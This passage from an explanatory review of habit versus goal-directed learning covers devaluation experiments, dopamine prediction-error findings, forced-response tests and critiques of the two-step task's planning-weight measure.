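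People fell into two clusters: some made nearly all their swipes for the valuable coin, and others divided them about evenly. The researchers classed people as goal-directed if at least about 65% of their swipes were for the valuable coin, and as habitual otherwise. They then trained a computer program to predict these labels from patterns of activity during training, after removing differences linked to how fast people swiped.

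Only the left posterior putamen gave a reliable prediction. Among the 108 healthy people used to develop the program, its accuracy was about 63%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Given one habitual and one goal-directed person from a separate group of 36 healthy people, the program would rank them correctly about 67% of the time. For the patients, the figure was 74%.

These numbers are modest, but the prediction held up in new people, unlike many brain-imaging predictions. It is less clear what it predicts. Participants who could say afterwards which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be in the goal-directed group, so some of the "habitual" people may not have known which swipe to avoid. Balleine and Dezfouli raise this problem about negative results. The training also lasted only 12 to 20 minutes in all and used the kind of ratio schedule that keeps rats goal-directed.

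Johri and colleagues found no reliable difference in the caudate or the prefrontal cortex. They suggest that those areas may matter more when habit and goal conflict, which happened only in the final test. They also say their study can't show whether the putamen activity causes people to act from habit.

### What dopamine teaches

Certain cells in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine in the striatum and elsewhere. In the 1990s, Schultz and colleagues found that brief bursts of activity in these cells match the reward prediction error, the bracketed term in the formula for updating cached values (O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*). This gave a plausible biological basis to the idea that habits are cached values.

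Petrie and colleagues cite more direct evidence linking dopamine to habits. In animal experiments, disrupting dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum impaired habit formation, and increasing it made habits form sooner. These experiments show that habit formation depends on dopamine there, but not what the dopamine signal means.

Dopamine also acts outside the habit system, and it responds to more than errors about reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured its release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. In the dorsomedial striatum and the nucleus accumbens, a lower part of the striatum, dopamine tracked errors in predicting both the neutral cues and reward. Planning requires this kind of knowledge of what follows what, which Tolman's rats seem to have learned in their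 unrewarded mazes.

The most direct challenge to cached values comes from dopamine recordings in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of tones, and go left or right for a reward depending on whether most tones were high or low. Dopamine in the tail barely responded to the reward. It rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and this rise shrank as the mouse learned the task.

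That is how an action prediction error should behave. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* gives the habit rule of Miller and colleagues as an equation, which in simplified form is

H ← H + α (a − H)

H is the strength of the habit, and a is 1 if the animal takes the action and 0 if it doesn't. The term in brackets is the action prediction error. With a learning rate α of 0.5 and H starting at 0, three repetitions produce errors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the action becomes less surprising each time.

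Greenstreet and colleagues tested this in several ways. The dopamine response was smaller when a mouse had just made the same movement to the same sound, and larger when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards made no significant difference. When the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail as mice chose, the mice gradually came to favour the matching side. The stimulation did not change the choice on the trial in which it occurred, so it was affecting learning rather than the immediate choice. The mice also did not come to prefer places where they received it. Collingwood (2025) later reanalysed the recordings in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain* and found that action prediction errors fitted them better than reward prediction errors.

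These results weaken the case for equating habits with cached values, but it is too early to drop cached values altogether. Greenstreet and colleagues did find dopamine responses to reward in the rear of the dorsolateral striatum, just in front of the tail. They suggest that action prediction errors also train habits in the dorsolateral striatum, which is reasonable but goes beyond what they measured. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats, so dopamine there may carry more than one signal.

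The same study suggests how control could pass from one system to another without an arbiter. A system that only repeats past actions can't learn the task alone, because it begins by choosing at random and then repeats its random choices. In the study's computer model, a reward-based system learns first. Once it makes the same choice consistently, the repetition system copies it. The reward-based system's links between sounds and actions then weaken as rewards become predictable, and the repetition system takes over. Similarly, silencing cells in the tail had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

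Both systems in this model are model-free, though. The reward-based one learns from reward prediction errors and does not represent which reward an action earns. The model can explain how one automatic system replaces another, but it has no planner, so it cannot explain why planning returned in Coutureau and Killcross's rats when the infralimbic cortex was inactivated.

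## The search for habits in human volunteers

Long practice often makes rats insensitive to devaluation, and researchers have tried to show the same in people. By 2018 only one published experiment had succeeded, and three sets of attempts to repeat it have failed. Researchers disagree about whether the volunteers in those attempts formed no habits, formed them almost at once, or formed them but suppressed them.

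### Working for snacks

The successful experiment was a 2009 brain-imaging study by Tricomi and colleagues, which also linked training to activity in the posterior putamen. Its 31 volunteers saw abstract images on a screen. One image meant that one key would earn M&Ms, and another meant that a different key would earn Fritos corn chips. Volunteers could press as often or as little as they liked. The snacks came on an interval schedule with an average wait of ten seconds.

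Sixteen volunteers trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each then ate one of the snacks until it stopped being pleasant, and took an extinction test with both images. Those with one day of training pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while those with three days kept pressing for it, much like overtrained rats.

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) ran five experiments comparing shorter with longer training to find a reliable way to produce habits. Based on the size of Tricomi's effect, they calculated that 16 people in total should give them an 80% chance of detecting it, but they used larger groups because small studies can exaggerate an effect.

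| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Tricomi's task, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
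| Tricomi's task, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In the shock task, a signal on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, and pressing the left pedal prevented the shock. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the volunteer that this wrist would get no more shocks. Volunteers cut their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74% on average, and to the other signal by only 2%. In the coin task, the researchers announced a stock market crash, after which some coins subtracted points instead of adding them.

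Volunteers adjusted to the change in all five experiments, and longer training made no reliable difference. The noise task came closest to showing one (p = .062), but the people with the most training adjusted at least as well as those with half as much. Long practice did change how the task felt in Amsterdam, where volunteers who trained for three days agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to remember to.

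De Wit and colleagues can't rule out that their training was too short. They cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form an everyday habit (range 18 to 254). But short training would not explain why three days were enough for Tricomi's volunteers. A small difference in procedure might explain it. Tricomi's volunteers heard only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack, so the one-day group took the test soon after hearing this and the three-day group two days later. In the repeat experiments, volunteers heard the instruction every day. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this detail is minor, but it could have made Tricomi's one-day group look more goal-directed for reasons unrelated to practice.

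### Habits within a day?

In 2022, Pool, Gera and colleagues, including Tricomi, published a larger test, *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans*. They ran the snack task on 306 people in four laboratories and registered their main analysis in advance. None of the five sets of results showed an effect of training duration. In one version, volunteers lay down and listened to recorded scanner noise, in case the discomfort of a scanner had affected the 2009 results. Gera and colleagues used a real scanner in 2023 and also found that one-day and three-day groups adjusted about equally, according to *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026).

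On average, then, people seemed to stay goal-directed however long they trained. But an average can hide different kinds of people, so Pool and colleagues calculated an index for each person:

index = (V after − V before) − (D after − D before)

V is the pressing rate, in presses per second, for the snack that kept its value, and D is the rate for the snack the person had eaten. "Before" means the end of training, and "after" means the extinction test. Suppose someone presses twice a second for each snack, then keeps up that rate for the valued snack but drops to 0.5 presses per second for the other. The index is 0 − (−1.5) = 1.5. It is 0 if both rates stay the same or fall equally.

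A cluster analysis split the 306 people into 94 who clearly adjusted and 212 who adjusted little or not at all. The second group contained 68% of the people with one day of training and 71% of those with three. Pool and colleagues concluded that the task may produce habits so quickly that most people already have one after a day, leaving little for further training to change. Gera and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their own data.

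Pool and colleagues also looked at questionnaires from 199 of their volunteers. People who reported little anxiety and worry adjusted less after longer training, as Tricomi's volunteers had. People who reported more failed to adjust even after one day. Since anxious people tend to avoid scanner studies, this might explain why Tricomi found an effect and later experiments didn't. But Gera's volunteers had also agreed to be scanned, and they showed no overall effect. Pool and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found no such link with stress.

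### Whether the snacks lost their value

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that most of the 212 volunteers were not acting from habit. A student who has just eaten a bowl of M&Ms may keep pressing a key to earn more because she doesn't have to eat them now and may want them tomorrow. She may also press because she is bored or thinks the point of the experiment is to score high, and pressing takes almost no effort. Pool and colleagues had raised some of these doubts themselves.

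A second argument is that habits are supposed to grow with repetition, so it would be odd for them to reach full strength in one day. It is weaker because rats on interval schedules can also become insensitive early in training.

To test their explanation, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which were worth money. They analysed data from 107 students, after excluding 16 who hadn't learned which image went with which reward. Fifty-five trained for one day and 52 for three. The students then read that, because of a crisis, one of the two treasures would reduce their earnings from then on.

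Again the amount of training did not significantly affect how much students adjusted (p = .166). But this time the program put 71 people in the sensitive cluster and only 36 in the insensitive one, and most of those 36 had adjusted to some degree. The researchers had predicted a single goal-directed cluster, so the result did not fully match their prediction, but it fits the idea of quick habits even less well. The insensitive cluster contained 24 of the 55 students with one day of training, but only 12 of the 52 with three days. The researchers suggest that the longer-trained students knew the task better and so found the new rule less confusing.

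The index turned out to understate how much slow pressers adjust. If a student presses only once every five seconds for each treasure, then stops completely for the one that now costs money, the index is 0.2, close to zero, although the student could not have adjusted more. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found students who never pressed for the treasure that cost money but were still placed in the insensitive cluster.

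Their main evidence is that students who rated the two treasures further apart in pleasantness before the extinction test adjusted more. The correlation was ρ = 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both measures rank people in exactly the same order. In the older snack data, people whose liking for the eaten snack had fallen more, relative to the other snack, also adjusted more, with a correlation of 0.20 in Pool's data and 0.28 in Gera's. Changes in hunger didn't predict adjustment in either dataset.

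These correlations make it unsafe to call the 212 habitual, but they don't show that all 212 were pursuing the snack. A ρ of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how people ranked, so some may have had real habits. The ratings and the pressing could also share a cause. A student who skims the message about the crisis, or who doesn't care about the money, will tend to rate gold and diamonds alike and press for them alike.

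The share of people insensitive to devaluation fell from 69% in Pool's study to 34%, but better devaluation may not be the only cause. The two studies also differed in their rewards and volunteers. An explicit announcement may also prompt people to think about what they are doing, though Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that other tasks with explicit instructions have detected stronger habits after long training. They accept that a group devalued by eating would have allowed a more direct comparison. A better test would assign people at random to weak or strong devaluation and keep everything else the same.

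### Cues that prompt an action

The strength of devaluation also matters for actions that a cue seems to trigger. *Motivational control of habits* reports a brain-imaging experiment in which 41 people learned which shapes, the logos of imaginary companies, went with which currencies. Separately, they learned which button earned each currency. When a shape later appeared while they were free to press, they pressed the button for the matching currency more. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. Nobody had practised pressing a button in response to a shape, so the effect can't come from a stimulus-response association built by repeating that pairing.

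Earlier work had found that such cues kept their influence after people had eaten as much of the reward as they wanted, which made the responses look like habits. In this study, the researchers announced that one currency was now worth nothing. While a neutral shape was on the screen, presses for that currency fell from about 9.7 to 1.1 per eight seconds, and the shape associated with that currency no longer reliably increased presses for it. The shapes for the other two currencies worked as before.

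The researchers had expected more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which they associate with controlling unwanted responses. Activity there fell instead, so they found no sign that people were working harder to suppress the response. In an earlier experiment, researchers made lemonade taste bad, and the lemonade cue lost its effect only if volunteers had to drink the lemonade straight after the test. A response that looks automatic can therefore still depend on the value of its outcome, provided the loss of value is complete and immediate.

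### Too little time to plan

All the tests so far gave people time to hold back. A volunteer might have a strong habit of pressing a key but decide not to press it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore favour tests that limit the time for a response. They point to a 2019 experiment by a Johns Hopkins University group (not Kuchibhotla's) that used a forced-response method.

Twenty-two volunteers learned to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar letters, and practised this for four days, with 1,000 trials a day. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the letters and let the volunteers learn the new arrangement at their own pace, until they had answered correctly five times in a row for every letter. This took 44 trials on average. With another set of letters, whose original arrangement they had barely practised, the same people needed 40 trials. The difference wasn't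 reliable, so by this measure four days of practice had produced no habit.

The volunteers then did forced-response trials, in which the researchers controlled how long they had to prepare, rather than letting them respond when ready. On each trial, the volunteer heard four tones, 0.4 seconds apart, and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The letter could appear at any moment from 1.2 seconds before that tone up to the tone itself.

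With less than about 300 milliseconds to respond, people could only guess, pressing any given key about a quarter of the time. Between roughly 300 and 600 milliseconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key for a swapped letter. With more time, they mostly pressed the correct new key. After minimal practice, there was no such rise in old-key presses. Half of the volunteers had already done the four-day training with other letters when they took the minimal-practice test, so general experience with the task can't explain the difference.

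The researchers explained this pattern as a race. The old response becomes ready first, the new response becomes ready later and replaces it, and the volunteer makes whichever response is ready when the tone sounds. In a simplified version,

P(old key) = A(1 − B) + ¼(1 − A)(1 − B)

A is the probability that the old response is ready when the tone sounds, and B is the probability that the new response is ready. The first term covers trials on which only the old response is ready. The second covers trials on which neither is ready and the volunteer guesses among four keys. The values of A and B below are invented to show how the curve rises and falls.

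| Time to prepare | A | B | Chance of pressing the old key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 450 ms | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 600 ms | 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 900 ms | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The habit in this model is just as strong at 900 milliseconds as at 450, but it no longer shows at 900, because a better response has replaced it. The full model, which also allows for occasional lapses, described 17 of the 22 people better than a model without a habit. After minimal practice, it did so for only one person.

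Fourteen other people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. When rushed, they pressed the old key even more often than the four-day group, although they needed about as long to prepare the new response. The model could predict this increase with only one change, making the old response ready sooner. More practice may therefore lengthen the period in which a habit can appear, without making the habit any harder to override. These volunteers also pressed the old key more often when they were not rushed, probably because they kept up the fast pace of their training.

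The length of the deadline may explain a puzzling result from Amsterdam. After the snack test, de Wit and colleagues showed each image for only 0.8 seconds and told volunteers to respond only for the snack they preferred. Volunteers responded about 22 times out of 27 for that snack and fewer than 3 times for the other, and the one-day and three-day groups did not differ. But in the forced-response test, old responses mostly appeared before 0.8 seconds. The Amsterdam volunteers also only had to withhold a response, not replace it with another. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite evidence from Du and Haith that practice makes the choice of a response habitual more readily than the decision to start moving.

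The swapped-key test is limited because it changes which response is correct without changing what an outcome is worth. The old key had always been correct before the swap, so a quickly retrieved cached value might produce the same early errors as a stimulus-response association. Work by Luque and colleagues, described by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, links time pressure to devaluation more directly. People who responded correctly were slower when an outcome had lost its value. This delay grew with training but appeared only under time pressure.

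### When habit and goal agree

A habit often produces the right action, but sometimes it has to be overridden. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) measured both cases in 60 people who did an online task over two days. A target appeared in one of four places, and the volunteer had 600 milliseconds to press the matching key. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of twelve positions. Most people did not consciously notice the sequence, but they still responded about 10 milliseconds faster in those blocks.

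Occasionally two targets appeared, and the volunteer chose between them. One place earned a point 80% of the time and the other 20%, and volunteers knew which places were better. They chose the better place most often when it was next in the sequence, less often when there was no sequence, and least often when the worse place was next. Volunteers who had gained more speed from the sequence on ordinary trials also tended to show a larger difference between the first and last of these conditions (r = 0.65).

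Wagner and colleagues modelled the choice as a sum of two influences:

P(better key) = σ(θ₁ΔQ + θ₂ΔR)

ΔQ is how much more reward the person has learned to expect from the better key. ΔR compares how often each key has followed the previous two key presses, whether or not it earned anything. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ set how much each influence counts, and σ converts the total into a probability. If the reward part comes to 1.8 and the habit part to 0.4, the person picks the better key 90% of the time when the two agree (1.8 + 0.4) and 80% of the time when they conflict (1.8 − 0.4). Without a habit, the person would pick it 86% of the time.

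Models that included this count of past repetitions fitted the choices better than models based on reward alone, which supports the value-free kind of habit that Miller and colleagues proposed. Some people also seemed to reduce the habit's influence when it conflicted with their goal. A model that allowed this was clearly better for 30 of the 60 volunteers, and a model with a fixed habit weight was clearly better for 7, though the difference in fit for the group as a whole was small. The task also can't fully separate a habit of pressing from a habit of looking, because someone who has picked up the sequence may expect the next target in a certain place and so notice it first.

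If healthy people can usually override a habit, findings about patients need re-examining. In an earlier experiment with the shock task, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder performed as well as others after brief training. After longer training, they made more responses than others to avoid a shock that could no longer come. De Wit and colleagues suggest that both groups may have formed the habit and that the patients were less able to override it, although the result had looked like unusually fast habit formation. In a related task, patients' errors were associated with poor knowledge of which action earned which outcome, but not with how well they knew which action went with which signal.

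The same reasoning applies to healthy volunteers who seem to have no habit. After four days of practice, the people at Johns Hopkins learned the swapped keys as easily as beginners, but pressed the old ones when they had only half a second to respond. If the researchers had stopped after the slow test, they would have concluded that no habit had formed. The volunteers who worked for snacks or gold may also have had habits that they suppressed, or they may have had none. Their unhurried pressing fits both explanations, but testing the same actions with a short enough deadline could show which is right.

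## Multi-step choice tasks and what they measure

Habits are hard to produce in human volunteers, so many researchers have looked for another way to measure them. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* describes the most popular one. Researchers give people a game with several steps, fit a learning model to their choices, and treat its model-free part as habit. Outcome values change throughout the game, rather than once as in a devaluation test, so every choice provides some evidence.

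The best-known multi-step choice task is the two-step task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced it in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). Their 17 volunteers each completed 201 trials in a brain scanner.

### One trial of the two-step task

On each trial, the volunteer chooses between two options, A and B, which were Tibetan characters in the original task. Option A leads to a second screen, X, on 70% of trials and to a different screen, Y, on the other 30%. Option B has the reverse probabilities. Each second screen offers another choice between two characters, after which the volunteer either wins money or gets nothing. Each of the four final options has its own chance of paying, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%. The volunteers knew that the 70% and 30% probabilities never changed and that each first option led mainly to one screen,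 but they had to find out which.

The useful trials are those in which a choice leads to an outcome it rarely produces. Suppose a woman takes a bus that usually goes to the harbour, but a road closure sends it to the market, where she has an excellent lunch. To have that lunch again tomorrow, she should take the bus that usually goes to the market, even though the harbour bus took her there today.

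In the task, suppose that screen X is worth 0.4 and screen Y is worth 0.5, meaning the chance of winning with the better option on each. A volunteer picks A, a rare transition takes her to Y, and she wins. She raises her estimate of Y to 0.6. If she plans, she now works out the two first options like this:

A: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

B: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

Before the win, the same sums gave 0.43 for A and 0.47 for B. The win improved B more than A because B is more likely to take her back to Y. A planner should therefore switch to B, even though A came before the win.

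A model-free learner doesn't use the 70% and 30% at all. *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action* gives a version of the usual formula for its first choice:

Q(A) ← Q(A) + α₁ [Q(Y) − Q(A)] + α₂ [r − Q(Y)]

Q(Y) is the cached value of the option the learner picked on screen Y, and r is 1 for a win and 0 for no win. The first bracket passes value back from the second step to the first, as in the lever and magazine example. The second bracket lets the reward affect the first choice on the same trial. If all cached values start at 0.5, α₂ is 0.2 and the learner wins, the first bracket is 0 and the second adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The cached value of A rises to 0.6 while B stays at 0.5, so the learner tends to choose A again.

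| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Common transition, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, win | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

The volunteers mixed the two strategies. Overall, they repeated their first choice more often after a win, as a model-free learner would, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as it would for a planner. Fourteen of the 17 showed the effect of winning, ten showed the planner's pattern, and seven showed both. The volunteers also tended to repeat their last choice whatever had happened, which neither strategy explains.

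### The planning weight

To put a number on the mixture, Daw and colleagues assumed that people combine the two values of each option:

Q = w · Q(model-based) + (1 − w) · Q(model-free)

The planning weight w runs from 0, for purely model-free choices, to 1, for purely model-based ones. In the example, the planner's values are 0.46 for A and 0.54 for B, and the cached values are 0.6 and 0.5. If w is 0.5, A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.52, so the volunteer would choose almost at random. If w is above about 0.56, she would lean towards B.

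To estimate w, a computer tries many combinations of w and the model's other settings, including the learning rates and the general tendency to repeat choices, and keeps the combination that makes the person's actual choices most probable. The median w was 0.39, and half of the volunteers fell between 0.29 and 0.59. For the group as a whole, the mixture described the choices better than planning or model-free learning alone.

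The fit holds each person's w constant throughout the task, so a w of 0.5 could describe someone who blends two values on every trial or someone who plans on only half of the trials.

Activity in the ventral (lower) striatum usually follows reward prediction errors, which most researchers thought came from cached values. In these scans, the activity also partly followed planned values, more so in people whose choices gave a higher w. Daw and colleagues suggested that planning may help to train the model-free system, which would then store the results of planning and reuse them without planning again. But blood oxygen in the striatum reflects more than dopamine, so the planned part of the signal may not have come from dopamine. Critics have since argued that the mixed signal probably came from flaws in the analysis.

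### Planning weight and devaluation

If a low w means habit, people with a low w should keep working for rewards they no longer want. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested this with 90 people online in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. Each person played two simplified versions of the task side by side, one for gold coins and one for silver, and every choice cost a cent. After 200 trials, the researchers told them that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more of those coins would earn nothing. The participants then had ten more chances to play each game, without seeing what they won.

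The sensible response was to stop playing for worthless coins. The researchers subtracted the number of plays for worthless coins from the number for valuable ones, so 10 meant a complete adjustment and 0 meant none. Most people scored near 0 or near 10. Those who had made more use of the common and rare transitions during training adjusted more, and so did those with a higher w. When people could take coins freely, they took about nine times as many valuable coins as worthless ones, so they had understood that one kind had lost its value.

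In that experiment, the colour of the screen's border showed which coin was on offer, so people could have avoided the worthless game without using anything they had learned about its steps. A second experiment, with 95 people, removed this shortcut by using a single game, with gold behind one second screen and silver behind the other. To avoid the worthless coin, people had to choose the option on the first screen that usually led to the other coin. Again, people who had used the transitions more during training adjusted their choices more.

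This is good evidence that w and devaluation tests measure something in common, but the overlap may be limited to planning. The strength of the model-free effect, the general tendency to repeat a choice after winning, did not predict adjustment in either experiment (p = .67 and p = .70). If model-free learning produced the habits, people with more of it should have adjusted less. Gillan and colleagues accept that model-free learning may have nothing to do with forming habits, but add that their measure may have missed a connection.

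The link in the second experiment may have a more mundane explanation. Someone who never worked out which option led to which screen would get a low w and also fail the devaluation test. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people had failed a quiz on the instructions, but a person can pass a quiz and still misunderstand the game.

### Planners with the wrong idea

In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Todd Hare and Carolina Feher da Silva describe a two-step task they had designed to study habit learning. Winning sometimes had a negative effect on volunteers' choices, which neither planning nor model-free learning could explain, so they concluded that people had misunderstood the game. They rewrote the instructions as a story in which each event had a physical cause, an idea they borrowed from a children's version of the task. With the new instructions,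 all evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that volunteers in earlier studies may have been planning all along, but with a wrong model of the task. A poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) describes two simulated players that only planned, yet standard analyses classified them as mixtures of habit and planning. One player believed that a symbol was unlucky, and the other learned at different rates from common and rare transitions.

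A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a volunteer repeats her first choice 60% of the time when she has learned nothing new. If she understands the task, each result moves that figure by 20 percentage points in the direction consistent with planning. Now suppose she thinks rare transitions are flukes, so results that follow them move the figure by only 10 points.

| Last trial | Chance of repeating, correct model | Chance of repeating, rare trials count half |
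|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 80% | 80% |
| Common transition, no win | 40% | 40% |
| Rare transition, win | 40% | 50% |
| Rare transition, no win | 80% | 70% |
| Average after a win | 60% | 65% |
| Average after no win | 60% | 55% |

When she understands the task, winning makes no difference on average, because its effects after common and rare transitions cancel out. When she discounts rare transitions, she repeats her choice ten points more often after a win. Researchers take exactly this difference as the sign of model-free learning, but she has no cached values at all. She is just making a mistake about flukes. (A win on Y says as much about Y after a rare transition as after a common one.)

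The critique shows that a low w need not mean model-free learning, but it is less clear that nearly everyone plans once they have good instructions. When other researchers gave the same story to a larger group of students, their choices again looked like a mixture, even after the researchers excluded everyone who had misunderstood the story.

### Playing without instructions

People may show the model-free pattern because they are confused about the game, so it is useful to know how they play when nobody explains it. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam, Maia and colleagues (2022) tested people on a version simple enough to play without an explanation. Four circles lit up on a screen, and people pressed arrow keys to select them. The common transition happened 80% of the time, and the second step had only one option. People played four sessions of 300 trials in a day, and many completed the first three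 before anyone explained the game to them.

In the first session, 67 healthy volunteers behaved like model-free learners. Winning strongly affected whether they repeated their first choice, and the type of transition had no reliable effect. By the third session, the group made some use of the transitions, but only 10 of the 67 were clearly planning. Planning increased sharply once the researchers explained the task's structure, and it increased about as much in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who had learned less of the structure by themselves.

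These results support Hare and Feher da Silva's view that instructions matter a great deal, but suggest a different account of what people do without them. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues fitted three models of planners with mistaken beliefs to the choices from the uninstructed sessions, and all three fitted worse than the traditional models. People could hold other mistaken beliefs, so this doesn't rule out confused planning. Still, the simplest explanation is that people who don't know how a game works repeat choices that were rewarded, and start to plan when someone explains the game to them.

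People can also know more about the task than their choices show. Even in the first session, the volunteers took about 399 milliseconds to press the second key after a common transition and 514 after a rare one. They were preparing for the likely screen, yet they chose as if they didn't know which screen was likely. A planner, as the formula defines it, would have used that knowledge to choose.

### Habits that look like planning

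The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated players that never look ahead but are mistaken for planners.

In the original task, a planner with the best possible settings won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, while random choices won on 50%. People who plan in this task therefore do a lot of work for no extra money. Animals are less likely to put up with this, so researchers who adapt the task for them usually make the good option much better than the bad one. In a simplified version, where the common transition occurred 80% of the time and the chance of reward was 80% on one screen and 20% on the other, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

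But clearer rewards also make shortcuts possible. One simulated player learned four rules, one for each result of the last trial:

| Last result | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Win on X | A |
| Win on Y | B |
| No win on X | B |
| No win on Y | A |

After picking A, landing on Y and winning, a player who follows these rules switches to B, just as a planner would. But the rules are stimulus-response associations, with the last result as the stimulus. The player learned them by model-free trial and error and doesn't need to think about where B leads.

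Researchers can distinguish this rule-follower from a planner by looking at the influence of earlier trials. A planner builds up its estimates over many trials, so a win several trials ago still has some influence, whereas the rule-follower responds only to the last trial. A second simulated player was harder to distinguish from a planner. It kept a running estimate of which screen was currently better and followed a fixed rule of choosing A when X seemed better and B when Y did. Older wins influenced it in much the same way as they influence a planner, so the researchers could tell the two apart only by fitting a separate model of each.

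In the original human task, the four rules produced only a weak imitation of planning, because one win is weak evidence of which screen is better. The second player's choices still closely resembled a planner's. Akam and colleagues nevertheless think there is strong evidence that people who know the task's structure do plan. The risk of mistaking a shortcut for planning is greater after long practice, because an animal or a person has had time to discover shortcuts.

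One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A leads mostly to Y for a while. A fixed rule such as "after a win on Y, choose B" then stops working, but a planner can adapt by updating its model. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task of this kind. Such tasks may be too hard for many people. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues tried reversals with 42 healthy volunteers, and most never learned the task, even after an explanation.

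Another version tests whether people can transfer what they learn. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships, and the volunteer picks a ship, which flies to one of two planets. Held et al. (2025), who used a similar task, explain that each ship always flies to the same planet. If a volunteer takes a ship from the first pair and finds that its planet is rich, a planner also knows which ship to take from the second pair, while a model-free learner has to learn that separately.

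### Repetition without value

The debate so far has been about how much people plan and how much they rely on cached values. Miller and colleagues, however, propose that habits don't depend on values at all and grow through repetition alone. If so, even a perfect measure of the model-free part of people's choices might not measure habit.

In the two-step task, a habit of this kind can't directly explain why people repeat a choice more often after a win. It would instead contribute to their general tendency to repeat choices, which was very reliable in the original experiment. Most researchers include that tendency in their models to improve the fit but pay little attention to it. If Miller and colleagues are right, it may be closer to habit than anything in the w formula, although people may also repeat a choice just to avoid the effort of reconsidering it.

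The effect of winning still needs an explanation, and Anne Collins has proposed one that does not require cached values. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025) summarises her argument that people often learn from reward with two other processes. One is working memory, which learns fast and takes account of rewards but can hold only a few recent facts, such as which key was correct for a picture. The other is a slow, value-free habit process.

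These two processes can closely mimic a cached value. Suppose a person remembers which of two keys is correct often enough to press it 80% of the time. Under the habit rule of Miller and colleagues, which *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* also uses, her habit strength settles at about 0.8 for the correct key and 0.2 for the other. The rewarded key ends up with the stronger habit, as if she had been adding up rewards, but the habit rule doesn't use reward. Reward only affected what she remembered, which affected which key she repeated.

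Collins tested the idea by reanalysing seven datasets with hundreds of participants. According to *RL or not RL?*, an early version of the work, working memory and a habit-like process together best explained the data, without needing values that build up gradually from reward. In simulations, the combination behaved much like a value learner, so researchers who leave working memory out of their models can easily infer cached values that aren't there.

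### A longer memory for rewards

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) also doubt that people keep a running value for each action, but for a different reason. Their 862 volunteers repeatedly chose among four options whose rewards ranged from 1 to 100 points and drifted over time. The researchers fitted models to the choices of most volunteers and tested how well each model predicted the choices of others.

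| Model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best conventional value learner | 60.6% |
| Running values, any update rule | 60.8% |
| Running values, compared across options | 65.4% |
| Richer memory of past rewards and actions | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 68.3% |

For the third row, the researchers replaced the usual update formula with a small neural network, a program that could learn almost any formula from the data. The network learned a formula very close to the usual one and predicted hardly any better, so the usual formula was adequate. The conventional learner was limited by having only one number per option to work with. When the researchers let the model keep a fuller record of past rewards and actions, it predicted as well as a neural network with no restrictions.

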